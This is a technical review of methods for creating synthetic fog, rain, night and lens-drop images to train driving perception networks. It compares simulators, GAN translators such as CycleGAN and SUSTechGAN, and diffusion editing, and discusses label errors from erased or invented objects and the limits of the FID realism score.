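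The software placed every object, so it can also save the class and exact distance of every pixel, and the position, size and speed of every vehicle. It can label a pedestrian completely hidden by fog and mark them as invisible. It can repeat the same scene in sunshine, fog and darkness, or stage a near-collision that nobody could safely film. Fog filters and rendering can't stage such events because they can't change what stood in front of the camera.

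The drawback of a simulator is that everything in the picture is artificial, not just the weather. The same few car models and building textures may recur throughout a town. Pedestrians may all walk in similar ways, and the virtual camera may lack the noise and lens flaws of a real one. A network trained on simulated fog therefore has to handle unfamiliar streets as well as unfamiliar fog in real images.

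More careful rendering can reduce these differences. In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) created Foggy Synscapes, a set of 25,000 computer-generated images meant to look photorealistic, each showing a different foggy street scene. They tested segmentation networks on images of real fog in and around Zurich.

Training on the simulated scenes gave better results on this real fog than earlier approaches had, and adding the data used in those approaches improved the results further. Simulated streets can thus be useful despite their artificial contents, especially for fine-tuning a network already trained on other images. This fits an earlier experiment, cited by Sakaridis and colleagues, in which a vehicle detector trained only on a very large number of synthetic images outperformed one trained on real datasets such as Cityscapes.

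Foggy Synscapes adds new streets as well as new fog, so better scores alone can't show which helped. A comparison with the same 25,000 scenes in clear weather would separate the two effects. The test on real images was also narrow. The description of the test set matches Foggy Zurich, which has only 40 labelled images, all from one city and one camera model. Foggy Cityscapes had also looked helpful on small test sets before its advantage disappeared on ACDC.

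## How GANs turn clear-weather images into bad-weather ones

A rendering program adds only the effects its programmers wrote rules for, so it may leave out the shine of a wet road or the glow of headlights. A GAN can learn such effects without those rules, but it needs photographs of the target condition to learn from, and its basic design does little to stop it from altering the objects that the original labels describe.

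### The generator and the discriminator

A GAN consists of two networks trained together. The generator produces images. The discriminator receives a mix of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. *Yes, we GAN* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) compares the two networks to a forger and a detective.

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the discriminator to give real images higher scores and generated images lower ones, and the second adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. Ideally, the discriminator ends up giving every image a score of 0.5 because it can no longer distinguish real images from generated ones. In practice, training can also end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a narrow range of images.

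The first GANs, in 2014, made images from random numbers. For driving, the generator usually starts from a clear-weather photograph and produces a version of it in rain or darkness, which is called image translation. Training would be easiest with pairs of photographs showing the same scene in both conditions, because the program could compare each output with the correct answer. But such pairs hardly exist, because traffic moves. Even ACDC's matched views of the same place show different cars and pedestrians.

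### CycleGAN's round trip

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only two collections of images, with no matched pairs between them. One experiment used 854 winter and 1,273 summer photographs of Yosemite.

For day and night, let x be a day photograph and y a night photograph. One generator, G, turns day into night, and a second, F, turns night into day. The discriminator D_Y tries to tell G's images from real night photographs, and D_X does the same for F's images and real day photographs. The full loss is:

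L = L_GAN(G) + L_GAN(F) + λ·L_cycle

The first term measures how well D_Y separates the real night photographs from the generated ones:

L_GAN(G) = E[log D_Y(y)] + E[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

E stands for the average over the training images. The algorithm adjusts D_Y to make this term as large as possible and G to make it as small as possible. L_GAN(F) is the same term for F and D_X, with day and night exchanged. The last term compares each photograph with itself after a round trip:

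L_cycle = E[|F(G(x)) − x|] + E[|G(F(y)) − y|]

The vertical bars stand for the difference in pixel values. λ sets the weight of the round-trip term, and Zhu and colleagues used 10. Without this term, G could turn a day photograph of a motorway into a convincing night picture of a market square. D_Y could not detect the mismatch, because its input does not include the day photograph.

Suppose a day photograph shows a grey car in front of a brick building. G darkens the sky and lights the windows and the car's rear lamps, and D_Y gives the result a score of 0.4. Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors to make training more stable, so this score gives G a loss of (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. F then turns the night picture back into a day picture. If its pixels differ from the original by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this adds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the loss. If G had replaced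 the car with a red lorry, F would have had trouble recovering the grey car, and the error would have been larger. A real night photograph goes through the same process in reverse, with F first and then G. The algorithm then adjusts both generators to reduce the total loss. After training, engineers need only G to make night images.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much each term helped on a task with known answers, turning Cityscapes photographs into maps of pixel labels. The mIoU was 0.02 with the cycle term alone, 0.07 with the GAN terms alone and 0.16 with both. A similar system trained on matched pairs reached 0.32. CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. The round trip does little to prevent a consistent swap like this, because F can swap them back.

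### Reusing the old labels

CycleGAN changes colours and textures much more readily than shapes. When Zhu and colleagues tried to turn dogs into cats, it barely altered the pictures. This weakness is useful for driving images because the labels from the clear-weather image still fit as long as each object keeps its place and outline.

The labels become wrong when the translator removes an object, adds one, shifts an outline or makes one class look like another. If it removes a pedestrian, the box surrounds empty road, which causes the same problem as a label on a car hidden by synthetic fog. If it adds a car, that car has no box, and training penalises the detector for finding it. An object can also fade until its label is technically correct but useless.

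In *SUSTechGAN*, Lan, Peng and colleagues (2024) provide a rough measure of how often objects become hard to find. They used four GANs to translate clear driving images into rain and night images, kept the original labels, and tested a YOLOv5 detector trained on BDD100K on the translated images. The rain images had 2,128 labelled objects and the night images had 3,292. UNIT and MUNIT are two other translators that don't need paired images.

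| Translator | Labelled objects missed, rain | Labelled objects missed, night | False detections, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27% | 46% | 1,193 |
| UNIT | 28% | 40% | 945 |
| MUNIT | 31% | 38% | 1,074 |
| SUSTechGAN | 19% | 32% | 870 |

A detector can miss objects that are present but dim, as it would on a real night, so these percentages are not rates of wrong labels. The team also did not report how many objects the same detector missed in the original photographs. But some images were visibly damaged. Lan and colleagues describe vehicles so blurred that they had almost disappeared, and CycleGAN's night images contained chaotic patches of glare.

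### Erased and invented objects

Some objects disappear because the training method rewards their removal. Suppose pedestrians appear in 10% of the clear images but only 2% of the real night images, and that G's night images are otherwise perfect. Then 100 out of 1,000 generated images contain a pedestrian, compared with 20 out of 1,000 real ones. The best possible discriminator scores each image by the probability that it is real, which is 20 / 120, or 0.17, for an image with a pedestrian and 980 / 1,880, or 0.52, for an image without one. G can therefore triple an image's score by painting road over the pedestrian.

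G stops being rewarded for erasing pedestrians only when they are equally common in both sets, after it has erased them from 80 of the 100 images. The old labels still list pedestrians in all 100. In practice, pedestrians are likely to be less common in the bad-weather set, since fewer people walk at night or in thick fog.

The cycle term penalizes erasure only weakly. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers about 0.1% of a 1280 × 720 image, so failing to restore one adds little to the average error. G may also avoid that penalty by leaving a faint pattern in the night image that F can use to rebuild the pedestrian. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes an experiment in which CycleGAN learned to hide features of the original images in its translations. On the other hand, CycleGAN's discriminators rate overlapping patches of 70 × 70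 pixels, so a small pedestrian affects only a small part of their score too, and we can't tell from arithmetic alone which effect is larger.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) tested the effect on brain scans in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They trained 11 CycleGAN models to turn one type of MRI scan into another. For every model, half of the training scans of the first type showed a tumour. The share among scans of the second type varied across the models from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. They then used a separate classifier to detect tumours in translations of 300 new scans.

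The classifier found more tumours in the translated images when the second set contained more of them, even though the same 300 originals were translated each time. The translator trained on an entirely healthy second set removed tumours, and the one trained on a second set with tumours in every image added them to healthy brains. The classifier was only 80% accurate, but the published pictures show the changes clearly. Two methods trained on matched pairs were less affected.

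The most extreme versions of this experiment had a far greater mismatch than a driving dataset is likely to have. Cohen and colleagues also aimed their warning at doctors who might read translated scans, and said they did not want to discourage using such images as training data. A network can often tolerate a few wrong labels among many correct ones. In the pedestrian example, though, wrong labels would outnumber correct ones four to one in the class where mistakes matter most.

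A GAN can also leave out objects that are well represented in its training images. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a segmentation network to compare how much area each kind of object covered in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. When the researchers used it to reconstruct real photographs that contained people, it produced plausible scenes without them. The pictures looked fine because the GAN omitted these objects instead of blurring or distorting them.

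Bau and colleagues' result shows that a convincing image is poor evidence that nothing has been left out. It doesn't show how often translators omit people, because these GANs generated every person from random numbers, whereas a translator can copy much of a pedestrian's shape from the input image. Engineers can check a translator for omissions directly by comparing the objects in each image before and after translation.

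Objects or textures can also appear where they don't belong. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, CycleGAN was used to turn horses into zebras and failed on a photograph of a man riding a horse. Its training images included wild horses and zebras but no riders. A street scene with an unusual vehicle could cause a similar failure.

### Ways to keep the objects in place

*CyCADA* (2017) adds a semantic consistency term to the loss. A segmentation network, already trained on labelled clear images, labels each picture before and after translation, and the loss rises where the labels differ. *AWADA* (2022) describes a version for object detection, which compares the network's class probabilities using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the network gives a pixel probabilities of 0.9 for person and 0.1 for road before translation, and the reverse afterwards, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 /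 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9), or about 1.76. It is zero when the probabilities stay the same.

This penalises erasing a pedestrian even if F can restore them later, because it checks the night image itself. It also catches consistent swaps between classes, as *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) illustrates.

The check depends on the accuracy of the segmentation network, which learned from clear images and makes more mistakes in the dark. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Mobile Semantic Segmentation based on Cycle Consistency* (2020) warns that giving this loss term too much weight can introduce artefacts for this reason. The loss may also make the images too easy, because it is lowest when a network trained on clear images still recognises everything. This favours night scenes with clearly visible pedestrians, although a driving network most needs practice with barely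 visible ones.

AugGAN, which Huang, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds segmentation into the translator. A shared encoder processes the day photograph and feeds two branches, one that generates the night image and one that labels the pixels. Labeling the pixels correctly requires the encoder to preserve information about outlines and classes, which the image branch can also use. The image branch might not use all of it, so this design makes the translator more likely to preserve objects but doesn't guarantee it. Training also requires pixel labels.

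SUSTechGAN uses a detector instead. Its loss is 0.8·L_det + L_adv + 10·L_cycle, where L_adv combines the two GAN terms and L_det measures a YOLOv5 detector's errors on the translated image against the original image's boxes. Box position errors make up 40% of L_det, and class and confidence errors make up 30% each. SUSTechGAN needs only box labels for training, so it suits the large datasets that lack pixel labels.

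Lan and colleagues also changed the generator. Most GANs train on small crops of images, which may contain a car but too little of the scene to show what a whole rainy street looks like. SUSTechGAN places one generator inside another. The inner one works at a quarter of the size and captures the overall look, while the outer one adds detail. Two attention modules help keep vehicles and signs distinct by giving more weight to some positions in the image and to some of the network's internal signals.

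The team measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. For rain, the full system had an FID of 67.3. Removing the attention modules raised it to 76.5, and removing the detection loss as well raised it to 79.7. The detection loss was meant to preserve objects, but it seems to have made the rain slightly more realistic too.

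SUSTechGAN also had the fewest missed objects in the table above, but that test favours it. A YOLOv5 detector trained on BDD100K supplied the detection loss for training SUSTechGAN, and the test used the same kind of detector. Using a detector of a different design would make the test fairer.

Another approach is to remove the mismatch from the training images. In *Attribute-Controlled Traffic Data Augmentation Using Conditional Generative Models*, Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues trained a day-and-night translator on close-up crops of cars and traffic signs from BDD100K, partly because the dataset has more day images than night ones. Using crops has another advantage that they do not discuss. If every crop in both sets contains a car or a sign, in similar proportions, removing one no longer makes a picture look more like night. The team shows examples of the translator working on whole street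 scenes but does not measure how well it preserves the objects in them.

### Several conditions from one set of labels

Engineers can also apply one translator after another. In *Multi-weather city*, Mușat, Fursa and colleagues started with labelled Cityscapes images taken under overcast skies. They trained three CycleGANs of the same design, one each for night, wet roads and snow. A fourth GAN added water drops on the lens.

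The fourth GAN could learn from matched pairs, because drops on a lens don't depend on the traffic. An earlier project had recorded Cityscapes pictures indoors through a pane with drops on it, which gave a clear and a wet version of each scene. The team applied this GAN to the overcast images and the three translated sets, adding four conditions for a total of seven. They also showed that the Foggy Cityscapes program could add fog to all seven and to the original images, since the distances measured for the clear photographs still apply.

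All these versions share the original labels, so errors can add up. If the night translator erases a cyclist, the cyclist is also missing from the version with drops and the one with fog.

Adding drops also made the images less realistic. Their FID, measured against BDD100K images, rose from 87 to 152 for the night images and from 116 to 227 for the snow images. Part of the increase may come from the comparison rather than bad translation, because few BDD100K images have drops on the lens. But the fourth GAN was trained only on overcast daytime images, so it had little chance to learn how a drop on the lens can smear a headlight into a bright streak at night.

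### How many real images a GAN needs

One argument against using GANs to make up for a shortage of images of rare conditions is that they need real photographs of those conditions. The discriminator learns what rain or darkness looks like only from these photographs, so the generator can learn only what they contain. SUSTechGAN's BDD100K version used 1,000 real rainy images and 2,000 real night images, and Mukherjee and colleagues' collection had 19,178 crops of cars at night.

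The photographs used to train a GAN need no labels. Labelling 1,000 images as carefully as ACDC's would take about 3,300 hours, so a GAN saves that work, but somebody still has to find the 1,000 images.

The last premise is that a generator trained on few images learns less about the condition and more about accidental features of the pictures. Suppose a team has 30 photographs of dense fog, all from one valley. The discriminator can use the valley's pine trees as easily as the fog to recognize real images, so the generator may start adding pine trees. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) surveys work on the problem of training with few images. If all three premises hold, GANs help least with the conditions that are hardest to photograph.

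Supporters can argue that unlabelled images are easy to collect. Zhu and colleagues point out that unpaired images are often plentiful. Lan and colleagues wanted heavier rain than BDD100K offers, so they took 2,121 frames from YouTube videos that included it. With a thousand such frames, a GAN can learn to add rain to any number of labelled clear scenes.

This answers the argument for night, and largely for ordinary rain and snow, where labels were the main shortage. It works less well for dense fog, where even a thousand frames may come from only a few mornings, and it doesn't work for conditions hardly anyone has filmed, such as a sudden whiteout on a motorway. A team that collects many unlabelled images could also use them to adapt the driving network directly, as CMAda did with fog around Zurich, so the GAN has to offer something that direct adaptation doesn't.

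Image translation may help by combining things that nobody has photographed together. If a team has clear pictures of wheelchair users and snowy pictures of ordinary streets, a translator could produce labelled images of wheelchair users in snow. But this is also the case where the translator is most likely to learn to erase the wheelchairs, because the real snow images contain none and the discriminator can treat any wheelchair as proof that an image is generated. To prevent this, the team would need one of the safeguards above and a segmentation network or detector that recognises wheelchairs.

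By combining weather effects, Mușat and colleagues produced night scenes with drops on the lens without training on any real example of the two together. This should work less well the more one effect changes the other, as with headlights on falling snow. How well it works is also hard to verify, because the team found only 14 real test images with drops at night and 12 with drops in snow in BDD100K.

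## Results of training on GAN images, measured in real rain and darkness

In published tests on real photographs, the gain in detection score from training on GAN images ranges from none to more than a tripling. The largest gains came in darkness, with detectors that had trained only on daytime pictures. Gains in rain were smaller, and using real rainy images to build a GAN wasn't always clearly better than training the detector on them directly.

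### Three kinds of synthetic rain

Tremblay and colleagues compared physics-based rain, GAN rain and a mixture of the two. They took front-camera images from nuScenes, a large driving dataset with weather labels, and kept only the frames whose labels agreed with historical weather records, leaving 24,134 clear images and 6,028 rainy ones. They trained a CycleGAN on 19,685 of the clear images and 5,419 of the rainy ones, and it learned to add wet roads, reflections and heavy cloud. For the mixture, they ran their physics program, which adds streaks and haze but no wetness, on the GAN's images.

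They had already trained their detector, YOLOv2, on the 19,685 clear images. They then added each kind of synthetic rain to 1,000 other clear images and fine-tuned a separate copy of the detector on each set. Training on heavy rain from the start did not work, so they trained on the physics-based rain in three rounds, at 25, 50 and then 100 millimetres per hour. They tested every copy on 1,000 real clear images and 609 real rainy ones. The scores are mAP in percent.

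| Remedy | Real clear weather | Real rain | Share of the rain loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.53 | 16.30 | – |
| Physics-based rain | 33.51 | 19.68 | 21% |
| GAN rain | 32.26 | 18.07 | 11% |
| GAN and physics-based rain | 30.59 | 19.73 | 21% |
| Rain removal, original detector | 32.60 | 18.30 | 12% |

The original detector scored 32.53% in clear weather and 16.30% in rain, a loss of 16.23 points. Training on physics-based rain raised the score in rain to 19.68%, recovering 3.38 points, or 21% of the loss. Tremblay and colleagues also report an improvement of about 21%, but they divide the gain by the original score in rain, which happens to be almost the same as the loss. One table in their preprint gives the original detector 24.70% in clear weather and 11.09% in rain, but the text and the main results table give the figures used here.

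The mixture did no better in rain than physics-based rain alone, and it lowered the detector's score in clear weather by almost two points. The success of the physics-based rain is surprising, because the rainy nuScenes images show dark skies, heavy cloud and blurred drops on the lens, but no falling rain. The detector therefore can't have gained much from learning to detect objects through rain streaks.

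Some of the gain may come from extra training on new scenes rather than from the rain. The original detector had not trained on the scenes in the 1,000 images, and the team did not fine-tune a copy on the same images without rain. The copy trained on physics-based rain also improved by a point in clear weather, as one might expect from extra training of any kind. The copies probably also had different amounts of training. GAN rain comes in only one intensity, so the copy trained on it probably had one round of fine-tuning, compared with three for physics-based rain and four for the mixture.

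The 609 rainy test images come from only 15 scenes, about 40 frames each, so a single scene with many parked cars could shift the score noticeably. This matters most for the smaller differences, such as the 1.6 points between GAN rain and physics-based rain.

Fine-tuning on the mixture raised the score from 7.5% to 21.7% on synthetic test images with the same kind of rain at 100 millimetres per hour. This gain of 14 points is about four times the gain on real rain.

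Tremblay and colleagues also tested segmentation. nuScenes lacked the pixel labels they needed, so they labelled 25 clear and 25 rainy images by hand. PSPNet, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, had an average precision of 40.8% on the clear images and 18.7% on the rainy ones. Fine-tuning it on Cityscapes images with physics-based rain raised its precision on the rainy images to 25.6%, closing 31% of the original gap, but lowered it on the clear images to 39.0%. The 31% figure is very imprecise because the test used only 25 rainy images.

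The order changed for depth estimation. The original network, Monodepth2, had an error of 2.96% in clear weather and 3.53% in rain. Its error in rain was 3.54% after training on physics-based rain, 3.40% after GAN rain and 3.29% after the mixture. Monodepth2 is trained to estimate distances that correctly predict how one video frame turns into the next. Rain streaks don't reappear in the next frame, which may explain why physics-based rain alone didn't help.

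For the last row of the table, the team trained a separate network to remove rain, using pairs of images with and without the synthetic mixture. They ran it on the real photographs before passing them to the original detector. This helped detection less than training the detector on physics-based rain. For depth, it gave the lowest error in rain, 3.09%. But it reduced the error in clear weather even more, from 2.96% to 2.25%, so most of the benefit can't have come from removing rain. The rain-removal network also adds a processing step to every frame.

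### Generated images against real ones

The GAN learned from 5,419 real rainy frames in nuScenes, which has object labels for them. Tremblay and colleagues do not report training the detector directly on those frames, which would have shown it real drops and dark skies from the same cameras, with correct labels. Using the frames to train a GAN improved the detector by only 1.8 points. The physics program improved it more and needed no real rain images.

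Using BDD100K images, Lan and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on real daytime scenes, then retrained it with 200 additional images of rain or night. These were either real or generated by one of four GANs, including their own SUSTechGAN, which uses a detector to help keep objects recognisable. They ran all the tests on real photographs.

Xu, Souly and Brahma, in *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*, ran a similar experiment for night driving. They recorded about eight hours of video, mostly on Californian highways, and labelled cars, motorbikes and large vehicles in 3,959 images, only 299 of them taken at night. They trained YOLOv5 on 3,511 daytime images plus either 150 real night images or 150 night images that a CycleGAN had made from daytime ones. They trained each version five times and tested it on 148 real night images.

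The table gives mAP in percent. The last column is the gain from generated images divided by the gain from the same number of real ones.

| Test and generator | Day images only | With generated images | With real images | Share of the real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, night, CycleGAN | 20.5 | 34.3 | 37.9 | 79% |
| Lan and colleagues, night, CycleGAN | 39.2 | 41.0 | 52.0 | 14% |
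| Lan and colleagues, night, SUSTechGAN | 39.2 | 46.9 | 52.0 | 60% |
| Lan and colleagues, rain, CycleGAN | 31.0 | 38.7 | 45.7 | 52% |
| Lan and colleagues, rain, SUSTechGAN | 31.0 | 42.2 | 45.7 | 76% |

Real images did better than GAN images every time, though the difference in Xu and colleagues' test was only about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Two of Lan and colleagues' published figures need correcting. They give 35.7% for CycleGAN in rain, but its scores for pedestrians, cars and trucks average 38.7%. They also give SUSTechGAN's relative improvement in rain as 47.4%, but that is the figure for real images, and SUSTechGAN's is 36%.

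The GAN's main advantage is that it can make more images. When Xu and colleagues added 3,511 generated night images, one for each daytime image, the score on real night images rose to 44.5%, 6.6 points above the result with 150 real images. The detector's daytime score hardly changed. Lan and colleagues also found that scores rose as they added generated images, until the improvement levelled off.

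These larger numbers make the comparison less equal, because both teams had more real images than they gave the detector. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their CycleGAN on 1,800 pairs of unlabelled day and night images. If they had drawn boxes on a few hundred of those night images and trained the detector on them, it might have matched or beaten 44.5%. The 3,000 real rainy and night images used to train SUSTechGAN came from BDD100K and already had box labels, so training the detector on all of them would have required no extra labelling.

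Xu and colleagues also changed CycleGAN's round-trip loss to preserve vehicles, making errors on vehicle pixels count ten times as much as errors on the background. The score on real night images rose from 44.5% to 45.5%, but repeated training runs often differ by more than that by chance.

Generated images were less reliable for testing than for training. The team took the detector trained only on daytime images and tested it on real night images and on generated ones. Its overall scores were close, at 20.5% and 18.8%, because large differences between classes happened to cancel out in the average. The detector scored 18.9% on cars in real images and 39.2% in generated ones, compared with 13.2% and 5.1% on large vehicles, and 29.4% and 11.9% on motorbikes.

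Some of the difference comes from traffic rather than image quality. The generated test images came from daytime scenes with 996 cars, while the real night images showed 2,055. In both sets, the detector sometimes mistook the lit lower half of a lorry for a car, so the generated images did reveal one real fault. Like DeepRoad's altered images, the generated night images are better for finding faults than for estimating how common they are.

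### Night and lens drops on a racetrack

*Vision in adverse weather* (Teeti, Muşat and colleagues, 2022) tested five detectors on a driverless racing car, which finds the track by detecting blue and yellow traffic cones. The team trained the detectors on sunny images, then added 637 generated night images, 560 generated images with water drops on the lens, or both. One CycleGAN used a video of London streets as its examples of night, and another used the team's own photographs as its examples of drops, so neither needed racetrack images taken at night or with drops on the lens.

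The real test images showed 1,548 cones after sunset and 1,197 cones through drops on the lens. These are the average scores of the five detectors, as mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Training images | Real sun | Real night | Real drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 83.8 | 26.6 | 52.0 |
| Sunny and generated night | 83.6 | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| Sunny and generated drops | 80.8 | 34.2 | 51.6 |
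| Sunny, generated night and generated drops | 81.2 | 60.8 | 54.2 |

Training on generated night images more than doubled the detectors' average score in real darkness. YOLOv5 improved most, from 22% to 73%. Training on generated raindrops made almost no difference on real raindrops, with small gains for three detectors and losses for two. Teeti and colleagues describe a loss of 1.2 points, but their table shows an average loss of 0.4 points across all five detectors, or a gain of 1.2 points without EfficientDet, which some of their other averages also leave out.

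The team suggests that night offered more room for improvement because the original detectors did so badly then. They also think night is easier to generate, since dark pictures contain fewer colours and details. Drops may also have destroyed more information than darkness did, since some drops in the test images hid cones completely.

Some of the benefit also seems to have come from more varied training images rather than from the particular condition they showed. Training on generated night images improved detection through real drops by 4.6 points, although those images contained no drops. Training on images with generated drops improved detection at night by 7.6 points.

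Cones are a simple target, with a standard shape and one of two bright colours, so a similar gain for pedestrians or parked cars is far from certain. Individual results can also be unstable. EfficientDet scored 55% at night after training on generated night images, but only 25% when the team added generated drops as well.

The racing experiment also lacks a comparison with simpler ways to darken a picture. Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues made this comparison in *Generative Semantic Domain Adaptation for Perception in Autonomous Driving*. They trained on daytime images alone, then with the addition of real night images, GAN night images or synthetic night images made without a GAN. They report that the GAN images worked better than the conventional synthetic ones for both classification and detection.

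### Several conditions at once

Mușat and colleagues started with Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects, already trained on the original overcast Cityscapes images. They fine-tuned one copy on each of the seven conditions they had generated from those images, and another on all seven together. They then tested the copies on real images from other datasets, including Mapillary's street photographs and DAWN's images of traffic in harsh weather.

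The table shows some of the results, with the average precision in percent. The ACDC scores are for segmentation and the others for object detection.

| Real test images | Number of images | Original network | Trained on the matching condition | Trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, night | 46 | 20.6 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| BDD100K, snow | 63 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 36.6 |
| BDD100K, wet road | 70 | 22.1 | 25.1 | 35.1 |
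| Mapillary, wet road | 99 | 17.7 | 16.1 | 18.2 |
| Mapillary, snow | 385 | 11.1 | 7.8 | 13.7 |
| DAWN, wet road and drops | 200 | 10.4 | 14.5 | 21.2 |
| ACDC, night | 400 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| ACDC, snow | 400 | 9.3 | 6.0 | 12.1 |

The team tested 16 combinations of dataset and condition. Training only on the matching condition lowered the score in nine of them. Training on all seven conditions raised it in 15, and the exception was a set of 12 images of snow with drops on the lens. A network trained only on one generator's snow can adapt to peculiarities that real snow lacks, and training on seven conditions makes this harder.

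Variety may also have helped more generally. The network trained on all seven conditions improved on the original, overcast Cityscapes images too, from 31.8% to 35.2%. Ordinary changes of colour, contrast and blur might have produced part of this gain, but the team did not test them. The gains of more than 11 points on BDD100K snow and wet roads were measured on fewer than 75 images each, while the gains on the four largest test sets, with 385 or 400 images, were between one and three points. At night on ACDC, the score more than doubled but remained far too low to be useful.

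A more dependable approach for fixed cameras is to photograph real weather and generate only the vehicles. In *Robust Roadside Perception*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2023) used cameras mounted above two Michigan junctions to photograph them in different conditions. A program then placed 3D car models on the empty road, and a GAN made each car look more like a photograph. Because the program set each car's position, it could label all the cars automatically.

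At one junction, a detector trained on 1,000 labelled autumn images did badly in winter. Adding 1,000 synthetic images with autumn and winter backgrounds raised its mAP from 39.7% to 45.8% in real snow and from 51.3% to 53.6% in normal weather. This mAP uses the pixel distance between a car's predicted and true positions, so it isn't comparable with the other scores in this section.

At the other junction, the GAN raised the score by about 7 points in rain, at dusk and on wet roads in sunshine, and by about 9 points in good weather. It evidently helped by making the cars more realistic, while the weather in the images came from the photographs. The method requires a clean picture of the empty road, which is easy to get from a fixed camera and much harder from a moving car.

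### Whether realistic images are more useful

To calculate the FID, the usual realism score for generated images, researchers run the real and the generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify everyday photographs, and record its internal signals just before it chooses a class. They then calculate the average of each signal and how the signals vary together:

FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

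μ_r and μ_g are the lists of average signals for the real and generated images. Σ_r and Σ_g are covariance matrices, tables that record how the signals vary. Tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. With only one signal, the FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the signal averages 5 in real night images, with a standard deviation of 2, and averages 4 in generated ones, with a standard deviation of 1, the FID is (5 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. The FID is zero when the real and generated images have the same averages and covariances.

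FID compares two collections of images without using their labels. Shuffling the label files so that every image had the wrong boxes would make the images useless for training but leave the FID unchanged. Like a GAN's discriminator, FID can also reward erasing pedestrians if they are rarer in the real night images than in the daytime originals.

Some evidence links a low FID to useful images. In the racing study, generated night images had an FID of 84 and helped greatly, while generated images of drops had an FID of 138 and did not help on real drops. Mușat and colleagues found a similar pattern on BDD100K. Their generated night and wet-road images had the lowest FIDs of the seven conditions, about 87, and training only on either kind raised scores on the matching real images. Training only on generated images of drops, which had an FID of 125, lowered scores on real drops.

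But Mușat and colleagues calculated these FIDs against BDD100K images, and the pattern did not hold well on other datasets. Training on the same generated wet-road images lowered scores on Mapillary and ACDC, and training on the generated night images lowered them on Mapillary. A low FID may therefore show that generated images resemble one dataset, including its cameras and streets, rather than wet roads or night scenes in general.

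Lan and colleagues' results allow a comparison between generators for the same condition. In rain, the ranking by FID was almost the same as the ranking by detection score. At night it was quite different:

| Generator, night | FID (lower is better) | mAP on real night (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UNIT | 61.2 | 42.5 |
| SUSTechGAN | 64.8 | 46.9 |
| CycleGAN | 71.7 | 41.0 |
| MUNIT | 83.9 | 43.5 |

MUNIT had the worst FID but the second-best detection score. The differences between the three older generators are small enough to be due to chance, so the table is stronger evidence that FID doesn't distinguish them than that it misranks them.

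Human judgement did not predict usefulness any better in Tremblay and colleagues' rain study, where people rated the GAN's images the most realistic of the synthetic ones, but those images helped the detector least. Sixty-seven people rated how realistic the rain looked in 42 images, six of each type. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs averaged 0.77, GAN rain 0.68, the mixture 0.52 and physics-based rain 0.44. Three earlier methods scored between 0.08 and 0.30.

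In a follow-up, 52 of the same people said that wetness made the GAN's images look rainy, while falling rain made the physics-based images look rainy. The real rainy test images had wet scenes and no visible falling rain, so in this respect they were closer to the GAN's images, which makes the GAN's poor result more surprising. Blur may be one reason for that result. The GAN's real training images contained drops on the lens, and it learned to imitate them by blurring the whole picture, although real rain mainly blurs distant objects. People may not mind this blur in a gloomy street scene, but it removes edges that a detector needs.

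In the Clear2Fog experiment, people strongly preferred one kind of fog, but detectors gained nothing from it. Training a detector on each set of images and testing it on real photographs takes more work than calculating an FID, and it uses up some of the rare images that the team was already short of.

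## Diffusion and video models as generators of bad weather

CycleGAN learns what night or rain looks like only from the photographs its developers collect. A diffusion model usually starts from a general image generator trained on a vast collection of captioned pictures, so it can often add snow to a street without any snowy driving images. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether diffusion models make better training data. Results on real roads range from no improvement to a nearly tripled detection score at night, and the generators still erase or invent objects.

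### Editing a photograph with noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. To train it, a program mixes each image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √a·x₀ + √(1 − a)·ε

The number a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t increases, so the image gradually disappears into the noise. The network receives the noisy image, the step and any guidance, such as a caption, and estimates ε. The loss is the squared difference between this estimate and the noise the program added, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

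Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, a is 0.25 and the noise is 1.2. The noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × 1.2, or about 1.44. If the network estimates the noise as 1.1, solving the formula for x₀ gives 0.97 instead of 0.8. Removing heavy noise in one step magnifies the network's errors, so the generator removes a little at a time and makes a new estimate after each step. The studies below used between 25 and 250 steps.

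A diffusion model creates a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it. To edit a photograph, engineers can add a moderate amount of noise and have the model remove it under a new description, such as "a snowy street". Noise hides fine detail before large shapes, so the road and buildings stay in place while their surfaces change. Adding more noise allows a stronger change of weather but preserves less of small details such as a distant pedestrian. Other models receive the original photograph as an extra input at every step.

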